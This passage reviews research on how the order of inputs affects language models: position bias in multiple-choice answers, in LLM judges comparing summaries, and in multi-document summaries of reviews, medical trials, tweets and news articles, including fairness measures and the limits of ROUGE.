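Researchers began studying the order of answer options closely in 2023. Zheng and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, found that models favour certain answer letters, and measured how much accuracy changes when the correct option is always given the same letter. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to the Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, suggested that order matters most when a model is uncertain between its top options.

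Ok and colleagues tested this idea on 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. They paired a question whose answer flipped with one whose answer stayed the same, and compared how close the model's two most probable options were in each. In about 85% of pairs, the two options were closer in the question that flipped. The pattern also held, though less strongly, among questions that the model got wrong in every order, so whether the model can answer a question doesn't fully explain it. This fits the explanation that a slight preference for a letter can decide the answer when two options are almost equally probable, but not when one is much more probable.

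These flips can change which model looks better. On tests with at least three options, moving every correct option from the worst letter to the best raised accuracy by 16.7 points on average. When Ok and colleagues rotated the options, 15.4% of model pairs swapped rank order in at least one rotation.

Small models show the effect most clearly. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026) gave two Qwen3 models 1,200 questions, each in eight orders. The 0.6-billion-parameter model changed its answer at least once on 77% of questions, and the 1.7-billion-parameter model did so on 55%. Averaged over pairs of orders, their answers differed on only 42% and 28% of questions, respectively.

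Khan and colleagues also stored the models' weights at lower precision, a common way to fit a model on a small computer. One question was which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. At full precision, the smaller model chose flashlights and extra batteries in all four rotations of the options. With 4-bit weights, it answered A every time, so it chose the flashlights and batteries only once, and chose hats and sunscreen, raincoats and umbrellas, and insect spray and jackets in the other three rotations. With 3-bit weights, its accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and its answers differed between two orders 75% of the time, as random guesses would.

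A preference for a letter is easiest to see in accuracy scores when the average is neither very high nor very low. With four options and an average accuracy of 98%, the position gap cannot exceed 8 points, because there are too few wrong answers to make it larger. When average accuracy is between 25% and 75%, the gap can be any size.

### Models as judges of summaries

Researchers often use a language model as a judge because people are slow and expensive. Paruchuri and colleagues used Gemini Pro to judge answers to questions about mixtures of text and images. Many of the questions required a paragraph-long answer. They showed the model all six answers to a question and asked whether the answers meant the same thing. On questions with short known answers, this method produced flip rates 5 to 11 points higher than checking each answer against the correct one. Some of the difference is expected,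 because checking against the correct answer misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

The order in which a judge sees two texts can affect its verdict. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect with summaries of 200 science articles from *The Guardian*. Four models summarised each article, which gave six pairs of summaries per article and 1,200 pairs in total. Four judges compared every pair in both orders.

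The researchers first had to control for length, because the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons. They had the models revise their summaries until nearly all were within 10% of a target length, and the longer summary's share of wins fell to 57%.

The judges initially had to choose a winner. If a judge chose whichever summary came first in both orders, it had chosen a different summary each time. The same was true if it chose whichever came second. The table gives the percentage of pairs for which each happened, with the article placed before or after the two summaries.

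| Judge | Article first: chose 1st twice | Article first: chose 2nd twice | Article last: chose 1st twice | Article last: chose 2nd twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.7 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 15.4 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 40.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 19.3 | 5.9 | 11.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 52.3 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 25.5 |

The flip rate over two orders is the sum of the two figures for a layout. It ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b with the article last to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. A judge that chose at random would have a flip rate of 50%, but it would choose the summary shown first in both orders about as often as the one shown second in both. DeepSeek-V3.1 did the former on 52.3% of pairs and the latter on 1.0%, which is a strong position bias.

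As a control, Zarei and colleagues also repeated identical requests for 50 of the articles, with the article last. GPT-4o-mini changed 1.6% of its verdicts and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed 4.1%, far below their flip rates of 46% and 33%. GPT-5-mini changed 12.8%, compared with a flip rate of 49%. GPT-OSS-120b changed 14.9%, compared with a flip rate of 24%, so a large part of its flip rate may be noise.

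In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. This pattern may not hold for other judges. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked nine models with up to about 12 billion parameters to compare a human summary with a machine-written one, always placing the article first. The smaller models tended to favour the first summary, which was next to the article, but the larger models tended to favour the last.

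Fang and colleagues found more position bias when the two summaries shared more of their wording, but Zarei and colleagues found that the pairs whose verdicts changed with the order were hardly more similar than the rest. This apparent disagreement probably arises because nearly all the pairs in the second study were very similar, while those in the first ranged from loosely related summaries to close rewordings. If so, position matters most when the judge has little else to distinguish the two texts.

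### Letting the judge call a tie

If judges choose by position when two summaries are about equally good, allowing them to answer "equal" should make their verdicts depend less on order. Zarei and colleagues repeated the comparisons with this option. A changed verdict could now be either a reversal, in which the judge chose opposite winners in the two orders, or a switch between choosing a winner and answering "equal".

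| Judge and layout | Flip rate without "equal" (%) | Reversals with "equal" (%) | "Equal" in one order only (%) | Flip rate with "equal" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, article first | 28.0 | 24.0 | 13.7 | 37.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini, article last | 45.9 | 42.1 | 0.8 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, article first | 27.1 | 12.8 | 26.4 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, article last | 48.6 | 32.3 | 24.8 | 57.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120b, article first | 25.2 | 14.3 | 24.2 | 38.6 |
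| GPT-OSS-120b, article last | 23.7 | 18.1 | 13.3 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article first | 53.2 | 69.8 | 0.1 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, article last | 32.7 | 30.8 | 0.0 | 30.8 |

Reversals became less common in seven of the eight settings, but the flip rate rose in six. The option would therefore appear to help if only reversals were counted, but would usually appear to do harm if every change were counted.

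A change between "equal" and a winner is arguably half as serious as a reversal, because it moves a summary's score by half as much if a win counts as one point and a tie as half a point. Counting these changes at half weight leaves seven of the eight settings within four points of where they started. By this measure, the option to answer "equal" mostly turns some reversals into a larger number of smaller changes.

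The exception is DeepSeek-V3.1 with the article first. Its flip rate rose from 53.2% to 69.8%, although it answered "equal" for only one of the 1,200 pairs, in one of the two orders. Mentioning the "equal" option in the prompt had made it favour the first summary more.

### What this means for scoring summaries

When the prompt put the article before the summaries and offered no "equal" option, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in 75.6% of its verdicts. If a study with this setup always put the same system's summary first, that system would win about three-quarters of its comparisons against an equally good rival.

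Choosing the order at random removes this advantage on average, but it also makes real differences look smaller. If position decides 53% of the verdicts and one system wins 70% of the rest, that system would win about 59% overall, because it would win only half of the verdicts that position decides. Asking for a verdict in both orders is better, because it shows which pairs have a stable winner. However, it takes twice as many requests and, with the least stable judges, loses about half the pairs.

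The verdicts that remain are mostly consistent with one another. Zarei and colleagues found that when a judge had a stable winner for every pair in a set of three summaries, it hardly ever preferred the first to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. Different judges also ranked the four summarising systems similarly overall, although their agreement on individual pairs was only fair to moderate. Averages over many comparisons are therefore more trustworthy than any single verdict.

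In another test, the judges first wrote an assessment of each summary and then compared the pair on four criteria, with "equal" allowed. The median flip rate was 42.7% for informativeness (how much of the article's important content the summary includes), 15.3% for factual consistency, 10.3% for coherence and 4.0% for fluency. The judges often called two summaries equally fluent in both orders, but they were less consistent about informativeness, which matters most when a summary has to represent a whole collection.

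Even a judge that gives the same verdict in both orders may be wrong. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with, so their results measure consistency, not accuracy. Scoring each summary separately removes the effect of summary order, but a judge checking a summary of ten hotel reviews still has to read the reviews in some order. If the summariser and the judge both give extra weight to the first reviews, the judge could give a high score to a summary that neglects the others.

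## Why a summary of a collection should not depend on order

People read a summary of ten hotel reviews to learn what the ten guests thought. The reviews usually appear in the prompt in whatever order is convenient, such as by file name, date or search rank. If a different order changes which points appear in the summary, or how much weight they get, then part of what readers take to be the guests' opinion is an effect of how the reviews were sorted.

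DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, put the argument in terms of film reviews. The critics' consensus on a film is the same whichever review a reader happens to open first. They treat the overall verdict that a summary should convey as a weighted mean, which for n documents is

overall verdict = (w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

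where z is the verdict of each document and w is its weight. The weights need not be equal. In a summary of medical trials, a trial with 5,000 patients should count for more than one with 50. That weight belongs to the trial and moves with it, so the total is the same in every order. The order affects the result only if some of the weight belongs to a place in the list.

### Ten comments on a plan

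Suppose ten residents comment on a plan to close a street to cars. Six are for it and four, or 40%, are against. If the model gives the first three comments double weight, the weights add up to 13, because three comments count twice and seven count once. If three opponents come first, the opposing comments get 3 × 2 + 1 = 7 of the 13, or 54%. If three supporters come first, the opposing comments get 4 of the 13, or 31%.

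| Opponents among the first three | "Against" share | Chance in a random shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/13 (31%) | 16.7% |
| 1 | 5/13 (38%) | 50.0% |
| 2 | 6/13 (46%) | 30.0% |
| 3 | 7/13 (54%) | 3.3% |

No single order gives the correct 40%, but the average over all orders is exactly that, so a tester who looked only at the average would find nothing wrong. The council reads one summary made from one order, and that order is rarely random. If the opponents organised early and the list runs by date, the summary will report a narrow majority against the plan every time someone generates it. A reader could not tell from the text that the same ten comments in a different order could have produced a clear majority in favour.

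### Why the harm is greater than in question answering

A summary of a collection is harder to check than a simple factual answer. If a model names the wrong film for an actor, anyone can look up the right one. But a summary has no single correct version to compare it with, so checking it requires reading the whole collection, which the summary was meant to make unnecessary.

Omissions are especially hard to notice. In *LLMs In The Public Sector* (2025), an article in the Singaporean public-service journal ETHOS, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Elena Glassman point out that readers can easily disregard an irrelevant sentence but can't react to one that isn't there. In one of their examples, a case worker relies on a summary of a client's history that leaves out that the client supports a relative with a severe chronic illness. The case worker may then wrongly assume that the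 client has time and money to spare. Likewise, if automated minutes leave out a minority view, people who read only the minutes won't know about it.

A summary that gives extra weight to the first comments also benefits the people who wrote them, whereas a wrong answer to a quiz question usually benefits no one. Li, Zhang and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Improving Fairness of Large Language Models in Multi-document Summarization*, give the example of a system that overrepresents negative reviews and so puts customers off good products. Order alone could have that effect if the website shows the newest or the angriest reviews first.

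Anyone who controls the order can exploit this. In the example of the street, putting three opponents first gives their side 7/13 of the weight, exactly the share it would have in a fair count if those three people had each submitted their comment twice. A council would probably delete the duplicates, but it has no reason to object to people who comment early or give their file a name that sorts to the top. The same incentive could arise in web search. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) points to Google's AI Overviews, which summarise several web documents in response to a search. If the summary favours the first document, a publisher who moves up the ranking may also get a larger share of the summary. Even where a high rank justifies some extra weight, a reader can't see how much the model gave or why.

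### Many different summaries are adequate

The most serious objection is that two summaries can differ without either being worse. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004) based their Pyramid method on this idea in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*. They had several people summarise the same news articles, then divided the summaries into content units, each no longer than a clause. A unit's weight is the number of people who included it, however they phrased it. In four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing, all four people mentioned the accusation against two Libyans, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three dated the indictment to 1991, so that unit has a weight of 3.

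People agreed on only part of the content. Four 100-word summaries together contained about 34 to 40 different units, and ten contained about 60. Under this method, the best short summary includes the highest-weighted units first. Suppose two units have the top weight, four share the next weight down, and the summary has room for four. It must include the top two but can add any two of the other four, so there are six equally good summaries. Some pairs of these summaries share only half their content.

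Two good summaries can include different points of equal importance, so a test that counted every difference as a fault would fail some good summaries. Only swaps of this kind are acceptable, though. Leaving out a point that nearly everyone would include is a fault, and so is changing "most residents support the plan" to "most oppose it".

How the model chooses between equally important points matters too. If it chooses at random, each of the four optional units appears in half of the summaries. If it chooses by position and the list is always sorted by date, the summary omits the late commenters' points every time. Each summary might be defensible on its own, but a council that used the system for every consultation would keep neglecting people who comment late.

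### Redundant documents and human habits

Documents in a collection often repeat one another, so it may not matter which of them a model relies on. Wolhandler, Cattan and colleagues (2022), in *How "Multi" is Multi-Document Summarization?*, examined nine sets of four news articles for which annotators had matched each statement in a human summary to its sources. A single article contained 70% of the statements, and two articles contained 95%. A model given the articles in a different order might draw on a different one and still report the same facts.

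This is a good reason not to expect large order effects in the content of ordinary news summaries. It applies less well to opinions, where repetition is itself informative. If eight of ten guests praise the quiet, the eighth says nothing new about the hotel but still adds to the count. If only one document makes a point, the other documents can't supply it. Wolhandler and colleagues also found that their automatic method was unreliable on medical studies, partly because a good summary of conflicting studies often states that they disagree, which no single study does.

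People may favour early documents as well. Mascarell, L'Homme and El Helou (2024), in *Which Information Matters?*, analysed human-written summaries from four news collections and found that the source that contributed the most information of its own was usually among the first three. But they didn't shuffle the sources, so position may not be the cause. In two of the collections, the sources are the articles that the summary cites, and writers may have cited their main sources first. Olabisi and Agrawal (2024), in *Understanding Position Bias Effects on Fairness in Social Multi-Document Summarization*, saw no such pattern when people summarised sets of 90 tweets in mixed order. Even a proven human bias would show only that the standard is hard to meet, because the council would still want to know what all ten residents thought.

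### What a fair test has to measure

Wording can vary harmlessly, so a fair test compares the claims in each summary. The tester splits the summaries into short claims and checks which ones remain when the order changes, focusing on the most important. The test also needs a control in which the order stays the same. The splitting needs care because, according to *QAPyramid* (2024), different annotators divide the same text into different units. The paper makes the division more consistent by using question-and-answer pairs built to fixed rules.

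The test also has to measure the balance of views. Giving each view the same share of the summary as it has of the documents doesn't work well when the documents are redundant, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization*. In their example, 67% of the reviews are positive and mostly discuss two topics, while the negative ones are spread over four. A summary of these reviews can match the proportions only by repeating itself.

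Their alternative, Equal Coverage, uses a model to estimate how likely it is that each document supports each sentence of the summary. The average for each group of documents should equal the average for all of them:

unfairness = average over groups of |coverage of the group − coverage of all documents|

In the street example, suppose the summary has four sentences. Each supporter's comment backs two of them, a coverage of 0.50, and each opponent's comment backs one, a coverage of 0.25. The average coverage over all ten comments is 0.40. The supporters' coverage differs from that average by 0.10 and the opponents' by 0.15. The unfairness is the mean of these two differences, 0.125, and the ideal is zero.

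A second measure from the same paper, Coverage Parity, averages the differences over many summaries before dropping the plus and minus signs. So a system that favours supporters in half its summaries and opponents in the other half can score perfectly on Coverage Parity and poorly on Equal Coverage. Testers need both measures, just as they need both the position gap and the flip rate.

*Question the Questions* (De, Gelauff and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser standard called justified representation. Its test was designed for public deliberations, in which organisers can put only a few of the participants' questions to a panel of experts. If the organisers choose k questions for n people, any group of at least n/k people with similar interests should have at least one question that represents them. In a five-point summary of ten comments, two like-minded residents would be enough to earn a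 point. This standard can expose a complete omission, but it can't detect every imbalance. A summary could pass whether it gave the four opponents one point out of five or three.

To measure coverage by position, the tester rotates the documents, as in the multiple-choice tests, and records how much of each document's content appears in the summary when it is in each position. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to videos, checking whether coverage stays balanced when their order changes.

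People can't score hundreds of opinions by hand, so *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) trained a small model on people's ratings of how well a summary represented an opinion they had written. On new examples, the model's representation scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.50, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-5, with five rated examples in its prompt, reached 0.42. With scores this noisy, a test could miss a small position effect unless it covers many summaries.

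Finally, a summariser that always writes the same text would pass any test of whether order affects its output. DeYoung and colleagues guard against this by also changing which documents are in the set. They delete between 10% and 100% of a film's positive reviews, then do the same with its negative ones, and check whether the tone of the summary changes to match. A good summariser should change its summary when reviews are deleted in this way, but not when they are only reordered.

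### Why overall quality scores can miss the effect

Many researchers score summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with one written by a person. Suppose the human summary of the street comments makes three points for the plan and three against. When the model reads the comments in one order, it includes all three points in favour and one against. In another order, it includes one in favour and all three against. Each summary contains four of the six points, so if the points are equally long, both get about the same score. Yet the two summaries would give readers opposite impressions of whether the plan is popular.

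Scores for fluency and factual consistency have the same problem. A one-sided summary can read well, and if it draws only on the first review, every sentence may be true to that review even though the summary leaves out the other nine guests.

For this reason, a quality score that stays the same when the documents are reordered is weak evidence that the summary does not depend on order. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022) called summarisers insensitive to order because shuffling the documents made no significant difference to their scores, except on one dataset. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) called position effects minimal in summaries of political news because ROUGE scores typically differed by less than 0.02. Neither result shows whether the balance of views stayed the same. Olabisi and Agrawal measured quality and balance separately, and found that quality scores hardly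 changed while several models favoured whichever group of tweets came first. Their measure of balance, the fairness gap, is the summary's similarity to the group it most resembles minus its similarity to the group it least resembles.

Comparing the summary directly with each source is better, but the choice of measure still matters. Of the three measures Ma used, only BERTScore, which matches words by their meaning in context, showed a statistically reliable advantage for the first article. The other two were a measure of shared word sequences and SummaC, which estimates whether the source supports each statement in the summary. Ma argues that because a short summary drops most details and rarely repeats a source's sentences, SummaC scores barely reflect which article the model relied on most.

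## Fine-tuned summarisers of reviews, medical studies and tweets

Before chatbots, researchers usually built a summariser by fine-tuning a transformer on thousands of document sets, each paired with a human summary. Three studies from 2022 to 2024 changed the order of the documents given to these models, and their results appear to conflict. Shuffling the documents hardly changed the average scores of most summaries of news and research, but it changed the verdicts in summaries of film reviews. Putting one group's tweets first made summaries more similar to that group's tweets.

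Most of these models were small by today's standards. PRIMERA, which was used in all three studies, has 447 million parameters. Xiao, Beltagy and colleagues (*PRIMERA*, 2021) trained it by removing representative sentences from groups of related news articles and having the model generate the missing sentences. It takes all the documents as one long text, with a marker between them.

### Average scores after a shuffle

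*Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* tested four summarisers on five collections of news, scientific papers and medical studies. The researchers shuffled the documents at random in one test and sorted them by similarity to the human summary in another. If a set was too long for the model, they cut every document to an equal share of the limit, so the last documents lost no more text than the first. The scores average three versions of ROUGE, on a scale from 0 to 100.

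| Collection | Documents per set | Model | Original score | Change when shuffled | Change when sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-News (news) | 2.7 | PRIMERA | 31.66 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Multi-News (news) | 2.7 | PEGASUS | 31.23 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| WCEP-10 (news) | 9.1 | PRIMERA | 35.50 | −0.86 | +0.11 |
| WCEP-10 (news) | 9.1 | LSG-BART | 35.76 | −0.98 | −0.18 |
| Multi-XScience (scientific papers) | 4.1 | PRIMERA | 18.31 | +0.07 | −0.04 |
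| MS^2 (medical studies) | 17 | LED | 19.66 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Cochrane (medical studies) | 9 | LED | 17.39 | −0.41 | −0.32 |

Shuffling lowered scores significantly only on WCEP-10. The drop of 0.41 on Cochrane may be chance, since the test had only 470 document sets.

Shuffling is a weak test, however, when the original order is arbitrary. Suppose each set has two documents, and a model scores 34 when the better one comes first and 28 when it comes second. If the original order is random, half the sets start with the better document both before and after a shuffle, so the average is 31 both times, even though order affects every summary. A shuffle also leaves two documents in their original order half the time, and the sets in Multi-News average fewer than three documents.

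Sorting by similarity is a better test. In the example, always putting the better document first would raise the average from 31 to 34. Sorting didn't change PRIMERA's score on Multi-News, which is evidence that the best article's position hardly mattered to its ROUGE score there.

Sorting the articles did help a different summariser on the same collection. In *Read Top News First*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested PreSumm, which picks whole sentences from the articles instead of writing its own. They trained a second model to predict how important each article was, and put the most important ones first. This raised one version of ROUGE from 46.25 to 46.57, a small but statistically significant gain that tended to be larger for sets with more articles. PreSumm tended to pick sentences from the beginning of its input, so it found more of the important sentences when the important articles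 came first.

### How a model learns a shortcut from sorted documents

WCEP-10 probably behaved differently because the order of its articles carried information. Gholipour Ghalandari, Hokamp and colleagues built the original collection (*A Large-Scale Multi-Document Summarization Dataset from the Wikipedia Current Events Portal*, 2020) from a Wikipedia page where editors describe each news event in a sentence or two and link to a source. Most events had only one linked article, so the researchers trained a classifier to find others by comparing their words and names with the editors' summary. When they checked 350 of the added articles by hand, 52% focused on the event, 30% mentioned it in passing or covered something related, and 18% didn't mention it.

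Xiao and colleagues kept at most ten articles per event, choosing them by a relevance score. According to *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization*, this left the articles partly sorted by relevance, and models trained on them may have learned to give earlier articles more weight.

Fine-tuning changes a model's parameters to make the human summary more probable given the documents. This strengthens the model's use of anything in the input that helps predict the summary, including an article's place in the list. Suppose the first article is about the event in 90% of the sets of training articles and the tenth in only 40%, with an average of 65% over all ten places. When the text doesn't make clear which article to rely on, relying on the first usually works, so training makes the model do so more. If the articles are then shuffled, the first one is about the event only 65% of the time, but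 the model still relies on it as heavily as before.

The scores fit this explanation. Shuffling WCEP-10 lowered both models' scores by almost a point, but sorting the articles by similarity to the human summary barely changed them, as expected if the articles were already in roughly that order. PRIMERA's scores did not drop on the two other collections where it was tested, so the weakness seems to come from the training data and not from the model's design. One could test this directly by fine-tuning the same model on a shuffled version of WCEP-10 and checking whether the weakness disappears.

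An ordinary test would not detect the shortcut, because the test sets have the same order as the training sets. The order may also have revealed part of the answer. If the relevance score came from the classifier, it depended on the editors' summary, which the model has to predict and which a real user would not have when sorting the inputs.

### Film reviews and medical trials in 100 orders

DeYoung and colleagues studied the verdicts in summaries of reviews for 9,095 films from Rotten Tomatoes, a website that collects reviews and publishes a short statement of the critics' consensus. Each film had about 27 short reviews on average, and the researchers treated the share of positive reviews as the correct verdict. They trained a small model to rate the sentiment of a text and used it to measure each summary's verdict.

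The researchers shuffled each film's reviews 100 times and generated a summary for each order. They measured how far each summary's sentiment was from the film's average over all the orders. Every difference would be zero if order had no effect on the model, but they found a fairly wide spread, which they published as a histogram without giving a single number to summarise it. Part of GPT-4's spread may be noise unrelated to order. They also tested GPT-4 on only ten orders for each of 100 sets, to save money.

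For medicine, they used about 2,600 reviews from Cochrane, a non-profit that combines the results of clinical trials to judge whether a treatment works. A program called RobotReviewer classified each summary as reporting a significant effect or not. If a share p of the 100 summaries reported an effect, the disagreement between orders is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which is 0 when all the summaries agree, about 0.47 when they split 90 to 10, and 1 when they split evenly. Most of the models reached different conclusions in different orders for some reviews. The spread was smaller for GPT-4 and for two older systems, one of which, QT, ignores order by design.

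Some of these changes may be errors by RobotReviewer. Even on human-written summaries, its classification matched the trials' combined result only 69% of the time. The film results are more reliable, because the sentiment ratings of human-written summaries had a correlation of 0.84 with the share of positive reviews.

### Deleting reviews

In their deletion test, DeYoung and colleagues removed positive or negative reviews of films with a mixed reception. The table shows how strongly the sentiment of the summaries correlated with the share of positive reviews. The last column shows the correlation when they generated five summaries of the full set and chose one.

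| Summariser | All reviews | After deletions | Best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| LED | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| PRIMERA | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| T5-Base | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Pegasus | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.92 |
| People | 0.84 | – | – |

The correlations after deletions look fairly high, but they don't measure whether the summaries changed by the right amount. Ideally, the sentiment of a summary would rise or fall as much as the sentiment of the reviews. The models' summaries changed too little when the balance of reviews changed, and tended to jump between clearly negative and clearly positive instead of following smaller shifts. The models were also too sensitive to the order of the reviews.

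GPT-4's correlation fell the most, from 0.90 to 0.68, though the comparison is rough because the two figures cover different sets of films. DeYoung and colleagues speculate that models may have memorised the published consensus in training, or that deleting strong reviews makes the task harder. If GPT-4 had memorised how critics received a film, deleting or shuffling the reviews would change its summary little, so its steadiness across orders would be less impressive.

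The medical version of the test used 139 Cochrane reviews with conflicting trials. The researchers removed trials so that the combined result should change from significant to not significant, or the reverse. GPT-4's summaries matched the new result 53% of the time, down from 64% on the full collection. PRIMERA's figure rose slightly, from 64% to 68%. Because the RobotReviewer classifier is so unreliable, these figures show little more than that the models didn't follow the change well.

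### Choosing among several summaries

A model that produces the wrong verdict may still be able to produce a better one. DeYoung and colleagues had each model write five different summaries of the same reviews. The fine-tuned models used diverse beam search, which builds several summaries at once and penalises each for resembling the others. GPT-4 simply answered five times at a temperature of 0.6. A separate model estimated the share of positive reviews, and the researchers kept the summary for which

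|sentiment of the summary − estimated share of positive reviews|

was smallest. For the comedy *You Don't Mess with the Zohan*, the correct share was 37%, and the sentiment of five candidates ranged from 0.24 to 0.43. The closest scored 0.41. It granted that the film has its moments but called the jokes crass.

This improved every fine-tuned model in the table, and most of them matched or exceeded the correlation of 0.84 for human summaries. Some of the gain follows from the design, because the same sentiment model chose and scored the summaries. Two of the researchers therefore compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA summaries without knowing which method had produced each summary. They judged the chosen summary closer to the human verdict significantly more often than the other. These pairs came from the fifth of cases where the two summaries differed most in sentiment, so the improvement on a typical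 film is probably smaller. ROUGE scores fell slightly for all the models in the table.

For the medical reviews, RobotReviewer classified each trial, and the majority classification determined what the summary should report. The system gave no summary if none of the five candidate summaries agreed with the majority, which happened for 36% of reviews with LED and 45% with GPT-4. Withholding a summary is reasonable when a misleading one could affect treatment, but a simple majority ignores how large each trial was.

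The target verdict is a share or a majority, so it doesn't depend on the order of the inputs. Choosing a summary by that target should make the final verdict less dependent on order. But the model still writes the candidates from one particular order, and the method can't choose a balanced summary if the model hasn't written one.

### Tweets in blocks

Olabisi and Agrawal measured which dialect groups a summary represents. They used 25 topics with 90 tweets each, 30 from each of three groups: African-American English, Hispanic-aligned language and White-aligned language. Seven models summarised each topic's tweets in five sentences, once with the tweets in mixed order and three times with them grouped by dialect. The order of the groups rotated so that each group took each position once.

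This rotation lets us separate the effect of position from the effect of the group. The first three columns of figures below give the average similarity between the summary and the block in each position, calculated from the published scores. The last two give the fairness gap between the most and least similar groups.

| Model | First block | Second block | Third block | Gap in blocks | Gap when shuffled |
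|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIMERA | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| BART | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| LED | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| T5 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| PEGASUS | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Six of the seven models showed primacy, and the second and third blocks fared about equally badly. PRIMERA's summaries were much closer to whichever group came first, but the quality scores did not reflect this. Averaged over all the models, ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that runs from 0 to 1, stayed between 0.14 and 0.15 in all four arrangements.

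Claude 3 Opus is an exception to Olabisi and Agrawal's conclusion that models favour the group that comes first. Its fairness gap was about 0.05 even when the tweets were shuffled, because its summaries were always slightly closer to the White-aligned tweets and slightly further from the African-American English ones. The order of the tweets had almost no effect on this difference.

Similarity reflects wording as well as opinions. BART, for example, sometimes copies tweets nearly word for word, so its summaries keep their dialect. A model that rewrites everything in standard English could draw just as heavily on the first block and show a smaller gap. The dialect labels came from location and census data, so they don't reliably identify an individual writer's background.

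Olabisi and Agrawal also counted the words that each summary shared with each tweet. When the tweets were in blocks, the summaries by BART, LED and PRIMERA shared up to three times as many words with tweets near the beginning. When the tweets were shuffled, the summaries showed no notable position bias. The researchers infer that models favour early text only when neighbouring tweets use similar language. However, shuffling may just hide the bias, because a summary based on a few early tweets also shares words with other tweets in the same dialect. Those tweets are all near the beginning in the block arrangement, but shuffling scatters them through the input.

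Nobody knows whether people would also have favoured the first block, because the writers of the human summaries had seen only the mixed order.

### Why the three results are compatible

The three studies used some of the same models, including PRIMERA. Its average score on Multi-News stayed the same when the documents were shuffled, but the verdicts in its film summaries varied with the order of the reviews, and its summaries of tweets heavily favoured the first block. The versions of PRIMERA had different training, but the studies differed more in what they measured.

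*Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* compared average scores over whole collections, where changes in opposite directions can cancel out. DeYoung and colleagues avoided this by comparing summaries of the same film with one another. They also found that the ROUGE scores of individual summaries changed with the order of the inputs. The average over thousands of sets can therefore stay stable while the scores for individual sets change, as in the example of the model that scored 34 or 28.

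Olabisi and Agrawal's fairness gaps are differences between averages over all 25 topics, so opposite imbalances in different topics can cancel out. BART's gap of 0.01 on shuffled tweets shows that it favoured no group overall, but any single summary may still have favoured one. This result is therefore also consistent with the unstable film verdicts.

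## News articles and videos presented in every order

Three documents can be arranged in six orders, so a tester can try them all. Ma did this with news articles about abortion, using Gemini 2.5 Flash without fine-tuning it for the task. The model's summaries were slightly closer to whichever article came first. Some tests of other current models found the same tendency, some found the opposite and some found none.

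### Three articles in six orders

Ma collected 120 articles from six American news sources, including *The New York Times* and the Associated Press, and labelled each by hand as supporting abortion rights, opposing them or neutral. The articles were grouped into 40 sets of three, each with one article of each stance and all of similar length. The prompt was to write a single neutral overview of 150 to 220 words that fairly represented all sides. Presenting each set in all six possible orders produced 240 overviews, with each article appearing twice in each position.

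Ma compared every overview with its three source articles using BERTScore, SummaC and ROUGE-L. BERTScore measures how similar the texts are in meaning, SummaC checks whether the articles support the overview's claims, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words that appear in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

Articles of all three stances scored higher on BERTScore when they came first. The table gives the average score differences between positions and the effect size η², the share of the variation in scores associated with the article's position.

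| Stance of the article | 1st place minus 2nd | 1st minus 3rd | 2nd minus 3rd | η² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | 0.038 | 0.028 | −0.010 | 0.072 |
| Neutral | 0.027 | 0.028 | 0.001 | 0.071 |
| Against | 0.024 | 0.021 | −0.003 | 0.038 |

The article in first place had statistically significantly more influence than those in later places in every comparison, while second and third place never differed significantly. Position had no significant effect on ROUGE-L or SummaC once Ma corrected for the number of tests, although the ROUGE-L result for the articles in favour came close (p = 0.055).

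### How solid the BERTScore result is

Ma generated one overview per order and had no same-order control like the one Paruchuri and colleagues used. The missing control matters less than it would for a flip rate, because Ma's result is a difference between averages of 80 scores, and random variation should not consistently favour the first article. Without the control, however, we can't tell how much of the change in any single overview comes from order.

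The statistics are also imperfect. With three places and n scores, the effect size follows from the test statistic F:

η² = 2F ÷ (2F + n − 3)

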